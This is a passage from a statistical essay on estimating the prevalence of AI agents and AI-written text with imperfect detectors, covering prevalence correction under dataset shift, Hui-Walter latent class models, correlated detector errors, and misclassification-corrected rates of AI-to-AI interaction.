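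The same idea works without a detector that scores individual items. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences had been written or substantially changed by a language model. They collected human reviews from before ChatGPT, had a language model write reviews of the same papers, and measured how often each adjective appeared in the human and AI sentences. The adjective "meticulous" became about 35 times more common in reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024.

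From these frequencies they calculated the probability of each sentence x if a person had written it, P(x), and if the model had, Q(x). The estimated AI share is the value of α that maximizes

Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

This method, a mixture estimate, treats the reviews as a blend of two known kinds of text and finds the proportions. To calculate P and Q, Liang and colleagues treated the adjectives in a sentence as independent, which is only roughly true. They therefore tested the method on blends they had made, with AI shares from 0% to 25%. The estimates were off by less than 1.8 percentage points for the conference that supplied the training reviews and by less than 2.4 points for two others.

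| Conference | Estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | – | 16.9% |

The true share before ChatGPT was presumably zero, so the first column shows the method's error on real reviews. The later increases are much larger than that error. But these are shares of sentences, not of reviewers who handed the job to an AI. When Liang and colleagues had a model expand a human reviewer's outline into full prose, the method counted the result as AI text.

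### Three kinds of change

Rogan-Gladen, expectation-maximization and distribution matching all recovered the 4% because only the share of agents differed between the benchmark and the platform. On both, agents received high scores 70% of the time and humans 3% of the time. These methods are designed for this kind of difference, which is called **prior probability shift**.

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of cases changes, but a given score still corresponds to the same probability that a case is positive. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the example of estimating opinions in one part of a population with training data from another. Similarly, a site for programmers might get a larger share of its visits from command-line tools than the benchmark contains, while the fraction of those visits made by agents stays the same. Averaging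 calibrated probabilities gives the right share of agents in this case, and the other methods generally don't.

Wu and Resnick point out that two kinds of visit can get the same score even though one is more likely to come from an agent. If that kind becomes more common, visits with that score become more likely to come from agents, even though the chance for each kind hasn't changed. Averaging therefore requires the chance that a visit comes from an agent to stay the same at each score.

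The third possibility is that **agents or humans look different** in the field data. A new model may write more like a person, or people may pick up phrases from chatbots. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the medical example of a virus that mutates and causes different symptoms. They call this concept shift, and they use the same term for changes in what counts as a member of the class. For example, a benchmark might label every account that uses an AI writing tool as an agent, while the field study counts only accounts that an AI runs. No correction based on the old labels can be expected to work after an arbitrary change of this kind.

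Changes in the mix of agent products are probably the most common problem for studies of AI agents. Suppose half the agents in the benchmark are product A, which gets high scores 90% of the time, and half are product B, which gets them 50% of the time. If all the agents on the platform are product B, the Rogan-Gladen estimate with the higher cutoff is 2.8% instead of 4%. González and colleagues describe the same problem in counting plankton, because biologists group many species into broader classes and one species may suddenly multiply.

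If the researcher had labels for each product, this would again be prior probability shift, with three classes instead of two. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* presents an algorithm for cases where the subclasses are unknown. The algorithm assumes that the data change only because the subclasses' shares change, so it would not cover a product with no counterpart in the benchmark.

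### One set of scores, two possible shares

The platform's scores alone cannot show which assumption is right, because both reproduce the observed scores exactly. If agents and humans each have the same distribution of scores as in the benchmark, the share of agents is 4%. If a given score implies the same probability of being an agent as in the benchmark, the share is 23%.

Working out what each answer implies can help. The 23% estimate is correct only if 37% of the platform's agents get low scores, compared with 10% in the benchmark, and only 23% get high scores, compared with 70%. A researcher who knows which agents are in use may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

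Wu and Resnick's Calibrate-Extrapolate framework makes this choice explicit. The researcher first uses labels to work out how scores relate to true classes in a base dataset. To estimate the share in a new dataset without new labels, the researcher must then assume that part of this relationship has stayed the same. Wu and Resnick simulated both situations and applied both kinds of method to each.

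| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Distribution matching | Averaging calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scores of each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| The scores of each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| The meaning of each score | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| The meaning of each score | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Distribution matching gave the 98% estimate even though the true share had risen by only about two points, from 31.2%. The weak classifier gave similar scores to positives and negatives, so when scores rose because the mix of cases had changed, distribution matching could fit the rise only by counting nearly every case as positive. Averaging, by contrast, understates real changes in the share. In the three-score example, its estimate can't fall below 11%, the probability attached to a low score. A strong classifier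 reduces both errors.

Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Distribution matching suits the first case, such as a disease causing symptoms, and averaging suits the second, such as a comment's words causing readers to find it toxic. AI agents seem closer to the first case, since an account behaves as it does partly because an AI runs it. Distribution matching or expectation-maximization is therefore a sensible default, provided that the benchmark contains the right kinds of agents and people.

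The choice of method can matter more than the sample size. Wu and Resnick estimated the share of toxic comments on news stories for every week of 2022, using about 1,150 labeled comments from each of three platforms. Sampling error was small compared with the gap between the two methods' estimates. Towards the end of the year, the methods gave opposite rankings of Twitter and Reddit.

### What comparative tests found

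*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) compared 24 methods on 40 datasets. With two classes, counting the classifier's labels without correction missed the true share by 26 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points for adjusted classify and count, 6 for a distribution-matching method called DyS, and 5 for the median sweep. No method was best on every dataset.

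These averages are a poor guide to the error for rare agents. Most of the test sets had at least 10% positives, and an error of 5 points would be larger than the whole share in the three-score example. The best methods' total error was also nearly three times as large with three to five classes as with two, which matters for a detector that separates people, scripted bots and AI agents. Expectation-maximization was among the best methods with more than two classes, while DyS and the median sweep lost their advantage.

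Schumacher and colleagues changed only the class shares, so their results apply to prior probability shift. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that most methods have been tested mainly under this kind of shift. González and colleagues tested other kinds of shift. They trained classifiers on 5,000 Amazon reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They created covariate shift by changing the proportions of book and electronics reviews.

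The table shows average errors in percentage points, with results for changes in both directions combined. In the first two rows that include a change of product, the classifier was trained on one type of product and tested only on the other.

| Change between training and test data | Counting labels | Adjusted count | Averaging probabilities | DyS | Expectation-maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
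| Share of positives moves by 50 points | 17 | 9 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Product type changes completely, share stays at 50% | 9 | 12 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Product type changes completely, share moves by 25 points | 13 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Product mix moves by 50 points, share moves by 25 points | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

Expectation-maximization went from joint best to worst when the product changed but the share didn't. When both changed completely, every method did badly. But when the product mix changed only partly (last row), three of the methods had an average error of about 3 points. This is a reason to include many kinds of agents and people in the benchmark for a study of agents, even if their proportions are wrong.

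The adjusted count also occasionally produced extreme errors, mainly when one class made up only 2% of the training reviews. In 46 of its 100 worst results, Youden's J was below 0.05, so the formula was dividing by a number close to zero.

González and colleagues also found that some poor methods improved when the data changed in a new way, because one bias happened to offset another. A single accurate estimate on a changed dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the change.

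### Checks on field data

González and colleagues know of no general way to reliably identify the kind of change, but several checks can still reveal that an assumption is wrong.

One check is to compare estimates at different cutoffs. If only the share of agents has changed, the Rogan-Gladen formula should give about the same answer at each cutoff. Suppose that on the platform where all the agents are product B, 30% of them get middle scores and 20% get low ones. The formula then gives 2.8% at the higher cutoff and 3.4% at the lower one. With 10,000 accounts, chance could easily produce that gap. With a million, the gap would be about 11 standard errors, which would rule out chance if the benchmark's error rates were known precisely.

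Agreement between cutoffs is less informative. Suppose half of the platform's agents now score like people, while the rest score as agents did in the benchmark. The platform's scores would be identical to those of a platform with 2% agents, all scoring as they did in the benchmark. Both cutoffs would give 2% and distribution matching would find a perfect fit, but the true share would be 4%.

Wu and Resnick recommend repeating the analysis with a second, independent classifier. If distribution matching gives similar shares with both classifiers but averaging does not, the assumption behind distribution matching is more plausible. For AI agents, the two detectors should rely on different evidence, such as writing style and network connections. If both relied on writing style, they could both miss agents that use the same new model and give similar but wrong shares.

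Another check is to run the detector on data that should contain no agents. Liang and colleagues' estimates for reviews from before ChatGPT were close to zero, as expected. Alpha, the tool Elazar and Antoniak used, failed this kind of test on review papers, which showed that the human text its estimates relied on was a poor match for those papers. Passing the test does not show whether agents have changed.

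The most direct check is to label a few accounts from the platform. In the three-score example, 49% of accounts with high scores are agents if agents and humans score as they did in the benchmark, but 96% are if a high score still implies the same probability of being an agent. Labeling 50 of these accounts would almost certainly show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Finding agents that look like people takes more work because they are among the low-scoring accounts. If half of the agents had become indistinguishable from people, about 2.3% of low-scoring accounts would be agents, rather than the 0.25% implied by the 2% estimate. Correctly labeling a random sample of 500 low-scoring accounts would then reveal about 11 agents instead of one.

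## Can error rates be estimated without trusted labels?

When nobody knows which accounts are agents, a researcher can partly check one detector against another that uses different evidence. Suppose one detector uses an account's writing style, another uses the timing of its posts, and neither ever flags a person. The style detector flags 90 accounts, the timing detector flags 80, and 72 accounts are flagged by both. The style detector therefore caught 90% of the agents that the timing detector caught. If the two detectors' misses are unrelated, the style detector's sensitivity across all agents is also about 90%, so its 90 flags imply about 100 agents. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

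Real detectors also flag people, which adds false positives to the overlap. Medical researchers handle this with latent class models, in which the true status of each case is unobserved. They estimate the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each combination of test results occurs.

### Six proportions for six unknowns

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to samples from two populations with different prevalence. In an invented example, 10% of accounts on a forum and 50% of accounts on a marketplace are agents, and each site has 10,000 accounts. The style detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and the timing detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The researcher knows none of these rates and sees only the following counts.

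| Flagged by | Forum | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 747 | 3,615 |
| Style detector only | 423 | 1,035 |
| Timing detector only | 953 | 885 |
| Neither | 7,877 | 4,465 |

The six unknowns are the share of agents on each platform and the sensitivity and specificity of each detector. Each platform has four counts, but they must add up to 10,000, so only three are independent. Two platforms therefore give six independent counts.

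The solution works because both platforms mix agents and people, but in different proportions. Subtracting a fifth of the marketplace's counts from the forum's removes the equivalent of the forum's 1,000 agents and leaves 24, 216, 776 and 6,984. The researcher can find this fraction because it leaves the two detectors' flags unrelated: the style detector flags 3% of the accounts that the timing detector flags (24 of 800) and 3% of the others (216 of 7,200). If the detectors err independently, the remaining counts describe people only, and the false-positive rates are 3% for the style detector and 10% for the timing detector. Subtracting five-ninths of the forum's counts from the marketplace's similarly isolates the agents and gives the sensitivities. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives agent shares of 10% for the forum and 50% for the marketplace.

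A second solution, with agents and people swapped, fits the same counts equally well. In it, 90% of the forum's accounts are agents and the detectors mostly flag people. Hui and Walter rule this out by requiring a test to be better than chance, meaning that its Youden's J must be positive.

Adding detectors or platforms increases the number of proportions faster than the number of unknowns. If each detector has the same error rates on every platform, R detectors on S platforms give (2^R − 1)·S independent proportions and involve 2R + S unknowns.

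| Design | Unknowns | Independent proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors, one platform | 5 | 3 |
| Two detectors, two platforms | 6 | 6 |
| Two detectors, two platforms, different error rates on each | 10 | 6 |
| Three detectors, one platform | 7 | 7 |
| Three detectors, two platforms | 8 | 14 |
| Four detectors, one platform | 9 | 15 |

The results of two tests in a single population can be consistent with very different prevalences. In *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) discuss a survey of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, in which a stool examination found a parasite in 25% of them and a blood test was positive in 77%. The true prevalence is 25% if the stool examination is perfect and 77% if the blood test is. It could even be 100% if the tests tended to miss the same people. Choosing among these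 answers with a Bayesian analysis requires prior knowledge about the tests, and Dendukuri and Joseph note that the prior would still influence the result even with an infinite sample.

Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated the prevalence at 2.7% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The match is reassuring, although the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study. It is also a little surprising, because Hui and Walter justify the assumption of independent errors with the example of tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of these were skin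 tests.

### Unequal error rates and similar platforms

*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) uses the name "Hui–Walter paradigm" for the conditions for estimating error rates without trusted labels: there are two or more populations, each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every population, and the tests' errors are independent once the true status is known.

Equal sensitivity is doubtful for AI agents, because different platforms attract different products. Suppose the marketplace's agents are slightly harder to detect, with sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.70 instead of 0.90 and 0.80. The method then estimates the forum's share at 13.7% instead of 10%, and the marketplace's at 52% instead of 50%. The estimated sensitivities are close to those for the marketplace, where most of the agents are, and the forum's share has the larger error.

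The two platforms' shares of agents must also differ substantially. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when the shares are similar. If the marketplace had 12% agents, we would have to subtract 83% of its counts from the forum's to remove the forum's agents. That would leave the equivalent of 1,667 people from whom to estimate the false-positive rates, with the sampling error of both full samples. If the shares were equal, both platforms would have the same expected counts, and we would again have only three proportions from which to estimate five unknowns.

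### Agents that both detectors miss

Independence is the hardest condition to defend, because an agent that imitates people well may fool both detectors at once. The following table shows 100 agents in two situations. In both situations, the style detector flags 90 agents and the timing detector flags 80, so each detector's error rate stays the same.

| | Misses unrelated | Misses overlap |
|---|---|---|
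| Both detectors flag | 72 | 78 |
| Style detector only | 18 | 12 |
| Timing detector only | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 8 |

When the misses overlap, the style detector flags 78 of the 80 agents that the timing detector flags. The Hui-Walter method then overestimates the sensitivity of both detectors, at 99% instead of 90% for the style detector and 87% instead of 80% for the timing detector. It therefore underestimates the share of agents, at 9.1% on the forum and 45.5% on the marketplace.

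Let c be the covariance of the two detectors' flags among agents, meaning the share that both flag minus the product of their sensitivities. Here it is 0.78 − 0.72, or 0.06. With large samples and independent false positives, the estimated share is

π̂ = π / (1 + c/(J₁·J₂))

where J₁ and J₂ are the detectors' Youden's J. Overlapping misses therefore shrink both platforms' shares by the same factor, so the marketplace still correctly appears to have five times the forum's share. Weaker detectors make the error larger. If each caught half the agents and wrongly flagged 10% of people, the same covariance would cut the estimate by 27% instead of 9%.

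Overlapping false positives have the opposite effect, and they matter most when agents are rare. Suppose the style and timing detectors both flag the same 1.3% of people, perhaps those who schedule their posts and write formally, instead of the 0.3% expected by chance. If the method compared a platform with 1% agents to the same marketplace, it would report 2.6% agents on the platform.

The most damaging case is a kind of agent that neither detector can distinguish from people. If a new product accounts for a quarter of the agents on both platforms, and the detectors flag it only as often as they flag people, the counts will match those from platforms with 7.5% and 37.5% agents. The method will estimate those shares, along with the old sensitivities of 90% and 80%. Checking the model's fit won't reveal the problem, because the model has six unknowns and can fit these six proportions exactly.

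With more detectors, the researcher can compare the observed combinations of flags with those the model predicts, but these checks are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which had correlated results among people with the disease. When they fitted about half a million datasets with a model that assumed independence, it typically overstated the sensitivity of the correlated tests, by a median of 9 percentage points, and understated prevalence. The 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value only 18% of the time, and 5% of the time in the largest samples, where the intervals were narrowest.

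The standard check, a plot of the correlations the model does not explain, identified the correlated pair in 12% of the datasets. In 65% it pointed to the other two tests, which were independent. The model had attributed the correlated tests' agreement to accuracy, so it could not explain the results of the other two.

By contrast, *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) finds that ignoring dependence generally causes little bias, even when a patient characteristic moderately affects both tests, and that adding a covariance to the model works well when bias does occur. The conclusions differ partly because Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated strong correlations, of 0.5 and 0.9. But the 2016 paper notes that dependence is greatest when a yes-or-no characteristic has a very strong effect on both tests. For AI agents, the product that runs the account could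 easily be such a characteristic.

Lewis and Torgerson explain that each covariance added to the model uses up one independent proportion from the data, and that a pair of detectors may need two covariances, one for agents and one for people. Two detectors on two platforms provide only enough independent proportions to fit the model without covariances.

### AI text on five million web pages

Visokay and colleagues used a latent class model in a study that counts web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, not AI agents. They took 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public web archive. To include enough pages from rare but heavily linked sites, they sampled websites separately in six tiers of prominence, then reweighted the results to match the archive.

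They used two detectors. An open version of Pangram, which its developer trained on labeled human and AI text, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only the pages with some English. The probability of each combination of flags follows the latent class formula. For example, the probability that both detectors flag a page is

π·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

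The study estimates the error rates using outside evidence as well as this formula. It uses the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as controls, a second population in which almost no pages contain AI text, so nearly every flag is a false positive. As a check, Visokay and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the control pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

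The controls also show why a single false-positive rate would have been inadequate. Visokay and colleagues set the detectors' cutoffs to flag 1% of human text in benchmark datasets. On real pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages in English and another language. Among the English-only pages, it flagged 5.2% of those on .com sites and 2.2% of those on .edu sites.

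The study uses a hierarchical model because the pages fall into 394 combinations of language, length, site prominence and domain type, and many of these groups are too small to give a precise false-positive rate. For each detector, the log-odds of specificity in a group are the sum of a baseline for the language and separate adjustments for length, prominence and domain type. The model estimates how much each type of adjustment varies, and it pulls poorly measured adjustments toward zero while leaving well-measured ones almost unchanged. The estimate for a small group therefore also uses data from groups that share some of its characteristics.

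Sensitivity estimates come from labeled benchmarks and vary between them. The open Pangram detector caught between 66% and 100% of English AI text, depending on the dataset. For fully AI-generated English text, excluding texts that overlapped with the detector's training data lowered the measured sensitivity from 90% to 73%. Keeping those texts would have made the estimated prevalence about 20% too low. The statistical model for prevalence lets sensitivity vary between datasets and includes that uncertainty in the result.

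The overall estimate for August 2026 is about 24% (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%), but the share varies widely between groups. It is 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English, and ranges from 6% on .gov sites to nearly 30% on .com sites.

### How independent were the detectors?

The model multiplies the two detectors' error rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Visokay and colleagues tested this on 1.77 million English control pages. 5,278 pages were flagged by both detectors, close to the 5,422 expected from independent errors, so their false positives are essentially unrelated.

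The two detectors' misses are correlated. On RAID, a benchmark of 2,891 AI texts, the correlation was 0.27, and both detectors flagged the same 1,670 texts, compared with the 1,512 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation was 0.18 on texts that people had written together with an AI, and 0.48 on a set of 400 English texts that appears only in the paper's appendix. Text length doesn't explain the correlation, which stays about the same among texts of similar length.

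Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of the model because its errors overlapped even more with those of the open version, which is from the same developer. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the open version missed but only 4% of those that the open version caught. Including both would have counted much of the same evidence twice and made the interval too narrow.

The overlapping misses bias the estimate downward. When neither detector flags a page, the model gives their agreement too much weight as evidence of a human author. The formula for c doesn't give the size of this bias, because the controls and benchmarks partly determine the error rates. Visokay and colleagues haven't calculated it either, but they expect it to be limited because the open Pangram model supplies most of the information.

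That reassurance also means that Binoculars provides little independent confirmation. Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of AI text on benchmarks, but only 8% to 13% of the pages that the open Pangram model flagged in the latest snapshots. Either Binoculars misses most AI text on real web pages or many of Pangram's flags are wrong. In the fitted model, Binoculars has a baseline J close to zero, which mostly corresponds to the first explanation. That explanation is plausible because Pangram's flags rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, but it makes the 24% figure depend heavily on a single detector's error rates.

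### What the narrow interval covers

The interval is only 1.5 percentage points wide because the sample is very large and the model's assumptions link the groups and dates. It includes sampling error and the uncertainty about error rates that the model allows for, but not the possibility that the model is wrong.

Visokay and colleagues refitted the model in 16 other ways. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every version that let prevalence change over time and the detectors' error rates change once after 2021. Holding the error rates fixed raised it to 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on a subsample, they let specificity keep changing from one snapshot to the next, and the latest estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. They could not tell from the data which version was better. They therefore describe the final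 level as conditional on specificity having changed only once.

The result is most fragile for pages with no English, which only one detector scored. That detector caught just 36% of the non-English AI text in the benchmark, which came from 2023 models. The reported interval for these pages is 15.4% to 18.4%, but estimates from the other plausible versions go as low as 13.3%. For English-only pages, estimates vary by less than 1.5 percentage points across versions.

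The model also treats pages from one website as no more alike than other pages in their group. But pages on the same site share editorial habits, and false positives also cluster within sites, probably because of page templates. Since the 5.1 million pages come from about 506,000 sites, they contain less independent information than the interval calculation assumes.

### From pages to accounts

The design could be adapted to count agents on a social platform, but researchers would need a random sample of accounts, because Common Crawl leaves out most large social platforms. They would also have to combine each account's posts and behavior, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. The study excludes texts of fewer than 500 characters for this reason.

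They would also need at least one detector that uses evidence of whether a person or an AI chooses an account's actions, such as their timing or how the account connects to the platform. A latent class is whatever makes the detectors' flags occur together, so two text detectors would find accounts that post AI-written text. They would flag people who use a chatbot to write and miss agents that mostly click, vote or follow. Using a different kind of detector would also make overlapping errors less likely.

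Old data would be harder to use as controls because, although text from before 2022 is easy to find, platforms may not have kept the timing and connection records that a behavioral detector needs. Researchers can still use accounts from that period to estimate how often the detectors flag people and scripted bots, as long as they include only activity from that period, since an agent may have taken over an account later.

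The benchmarks would have to consist of accounts run by agents, with separate error rates for different products where possible. Hui and Walter suggest that the two populations could be subgroups of a larger one, such as different age groups. On a platform, these might be new and long-standing accounts, which probably differ in their share of agents. But the agents in each group probably also come from different products, which would break the assumption that each detector is equally sensitive in both groups. Using three detectors would help, because on two platforms they give 14 proportions for estimating eight unknowns. The other six could be used to estimate covariances or differences in error rates.

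Even then, a few trusted labels for unflagged accounts would help. In the example where a quarter of the agents belong to a product that both detectors classify as human, correctly labeling 1,000 unflagged forum accounts would reveal about 29 agents, while the Hui-Walter method predicts two.

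## How do errors at both ends distort rates of AI-to-AI interaction?

A reply, message or code review has two participants, or endpoints. An interaction is AI-to-AI if both endpoints are agents, agent-human if one is, and human-human if neither is. To estimate the share of each type, a researcher has to label both endpoints, and either label can be wrong. A detector that catches 90% of agents recognizes both endpoints in only 81% of AI-to-AI interactions. It also mislabels some other interactions as AI-to-AI.

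### The interaction matrix

Berry and colleagues extended their matrix correction from group sizes to the connections between group members. If errors at the two endpoints are independent, the probability of any pair of labels is the product of two single-label probabilities. For example, an agent-human interaction is labeled AI-to-AI with probability Se(1 − Sp), because the detector must catch the agent and wrongly flag the human. The columns below show the true type and the rows show the label.

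| | Truly AI-to-AI | Truly agent-human | Truly human-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled AI-to-AI | Se² | Se(1 − Sp) | (1 − Sp)² |
| Labeled agent-human | 2Se(1 − Se) | Se·Sp + (1 − Se)(1 − Sp) | 2Sp(1 − Sp) |
| Labeled human-human | (1 − Se)² | (1 − Se)Sp | Sp² |

The factor of 2 appears because the detector could make its one mistake at either end.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 interactions, of which 1% are AI-to-AI, 8% are agent-human and 91% are human-human. The detector from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, would label them as follows.

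| | Truly AI-to-AI | Truly agent-human | Truly human-human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled AI-to-AI | 810 | 216 | 82 | 1,108 |
| Labeled agent-human | 180 | 7,008 | 5,296 | 12,484 |
| Labeled human-human | 10 | 776 | 85,622 | 86,408 |
| Total | 1,000 | 8,000 | 91,000 | 100,000 |

The measured shares are 1.1% AI-to-AI, 12.5% agent-human and 86.4% human-human. The AI-to-AI share is almost right, but only by luck, because the detector misses 190 AI-to-AI interactions and wrongly counts 298 others as AI-to-AI. The agent-human share is much too high because a single false positive makes a human-human interaction count as agent-human. If only 0.1% of interactions were AI-to-AI and 8% were still agent-human, the measured AI-to-AI share would be 0.38%, almost four times the true share.

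Epidemiologists use similar matrices when they may have misclassified both a patient's exposure to something and the patient's disease. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* traces the matrix method to work by Barron in 1977. Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020), in *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, distinguish two conditions that the table above requires. Errors are "nondifferential" if the error rates at one end don't depend on the true type at the other, so the detector catches an agent equally often whether it is talking to a person or to another agent. They are "independent" if, once the true types are known, an error at one end says nothing about whether there is an error at the other. (Errors at the two ends are often related in practice, which requires different methods.)

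### Do agents seek each other out?

Researchers often want to know whether agents interact with each other more than they would by chance. Network researchers call a tendency to interact with one's own kind homophily. Detector errors can distort estimates of homophily even when the AI-to-AI share looks right.

In the example, 1% of interactions are AI-to-AI and 8% are agent-human. Agents make up 5% of endpoints, which is the 1% plus half of the 8%. If partners were matched at random, 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, of interactions would be AI-to-AI, so the true share is four times what chance would predict. The detector flags 7.35% of endpoints, which raises the share expected by chance to 0.54%. The measured AI-to-AI share is 1.1%, only about twice the share expected by chance.

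| | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of endpoints | 5% | 7.35% |
| AI-to-AI share expected by chance | 0.25% | 0.54% |
| AI-to-AI share | 1% | 1.11% |
| AI-to-AI share ÷ share expected by chance | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of agents' interactions that are with other agents | 20% | 15% |
| Coleman's homophily index | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Coleman's index, in the last row, compares the share w of a group's interactions that are with its own members to the group's share p of the population. When w is larger than p, the index is

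(w − p) / (1 − p)

The index is 0 for random mixing and 1 for a group whose members interact only with each other. When w is smaller than p, the denominator is p, so a group whose members never interact with each other scores −1. The values in the table assume that agents and people are equally active, so that agents make up the same share of accounts as of endpoints.

Another common measure, Newman's assortativity coefficient, is the correlation between the labels at the two ends of a connection (*Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata*, 2019). In this example it equals Coleman's index. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (2022) warns that assortativity can be misleading when groups differ greatly in size, and that a single number cannot show that one group mixes differently from the other. Both problems apply when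 agents are rare. In the example, agents interact with other agents four times as often as expected by chance, while people interact with other people only 1% more often than expected (95.8% of their interactions instead of 95%).

All these measures give more weight to accounts with more connections. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2020), in *Going beyond accuracy*, instead calculate the fraction of each group member's contacts who are also in the group, then average those fractions. Suppose one agent has 1,000 contacts, of whom 10% are agents, and nine others have 10 contacts each, of whom half are agents. Pooling all these contacts gives the agent share for the typical interaction, 13%, while averaging across the ten agents gives the share for the typical agent, 46%.

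### AI-to-AI labels without any AI-to-AI interaction

Suppose that on another platform, 1% of interactions are agent-human, the rest are human-human, and none are AI-to-AI. Out of a million interactions, the same detector would still label about 1,160 as AI-to-AI. About 270 of these would be agent-human interactions in which it wrongly flagged the person, and the other 891 would be human-human interactions in which it wrongly flagged both people. The detector wrongly flags both people in only 0.09% of human-human interactions, but there are 990,000 of them.

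The detector would also flag 3.4% of endpoints, and random mixing at that rate would produce about 1,180 AI-to-AI interactions. A researcher who used the uncorrected labels would therefore conclude that agents interact with each other about as often as expected by chance, when they never do.

### Inverting the matrix

Multiplying the measured shares by the inverse of the matrix recovers the true ones. For the AI-to-AI share, this simplifies to

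AI-to-AI share = [t − 2(1 − Sp)q + (1 − Sp)²] / J²

where t is the share of interactions labeled AI-to-AI, q is the flagged share of endpoints, and J is Youden's J, which is 0.87 for this detector. In the first example,

(0.01108 − 0.06 × 0.0735 + 0.0009) / 0.7569 = 1%

The corrected share is 0 on the platform where agents never interact. In a real sample, chance variation can make it negative, as with the Rogan-Gladen formula.

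Dividing the corrected share by its chance level (the square of the agents' corrected share of endpoints) cancels J², and sensitivity disappears from the formula:

AI-to-AI share ÷ share expected by chance = [t − 2(1 − Sp)q + (1 − Sp)²] / (q + Sp − 1)²

So the uncorrected ratio is right even if the detector misses most agents, as long as it never flags people and misses agents equally often whoever they interact with. But the ratio depends heavily on specificity. The following table uses the same measured shares as before.

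| Assumed specificity | Agents' share of endpoints | AI-to-AI share | AI-to-AI share ÷ share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 5.5% | 1.05% | 3.4 |
| 0.970 | 5.0% | 1.00% | 4.0 |
| 0.965 | 4.5% | 0.96% | 4.8 |

Changing the assumed specificity by half a percentage point barely affects the AI-to-AI share but changes the ratio a lot. A study with only a rough estimate of its false-positive rate could therefore report the corrected share with some confidence, but not the degree of homophily.

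### Why the correction adds noise

If two agent-human interactions swap partners, so that the two agents interact with each other and so do the two people, the number of AI-to-AI interactions rises by one. With the example detector, the number labeled AI-to-AI rises by only 0.76 on average, which is J². The swap changes only who is paired with whom, and the labels reflect that change only as far as the detector can tell agents from people at both ends of an interaction.

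The matrix has three eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies particular combinations of the shares: 1 for the total, J for differences in how many endpoints are agents, and J² for differences in who interacts with whom. Inverting the matrix divides by these factors, which enlarges the sampling error. *Multi-Dimensional Randomized Response* (2020), on surveys that scramble answers to protect privacy, relates the growth in error to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 1/J² here. If the error rates are known exactly and the sampled interactions are independent, the correction can multiply the variance of the AI-to-AI share by up to 1/J⁴.

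| Detector | J | Increase in variance, agents' share | Maximum increase in variance, AI-to-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% error in each group | 0.80 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 20% error in each group | 0.60 | 2.8 times | 7.7 times |
| 30% error in each group | 0.40 | 6.3 times | 39 times |

In the first example, correction raises the variance by a factor of about 1.6, close to the maximum. With 10,000 interactions, the standard error would rise from 0.10 to 0.13 percentage points.

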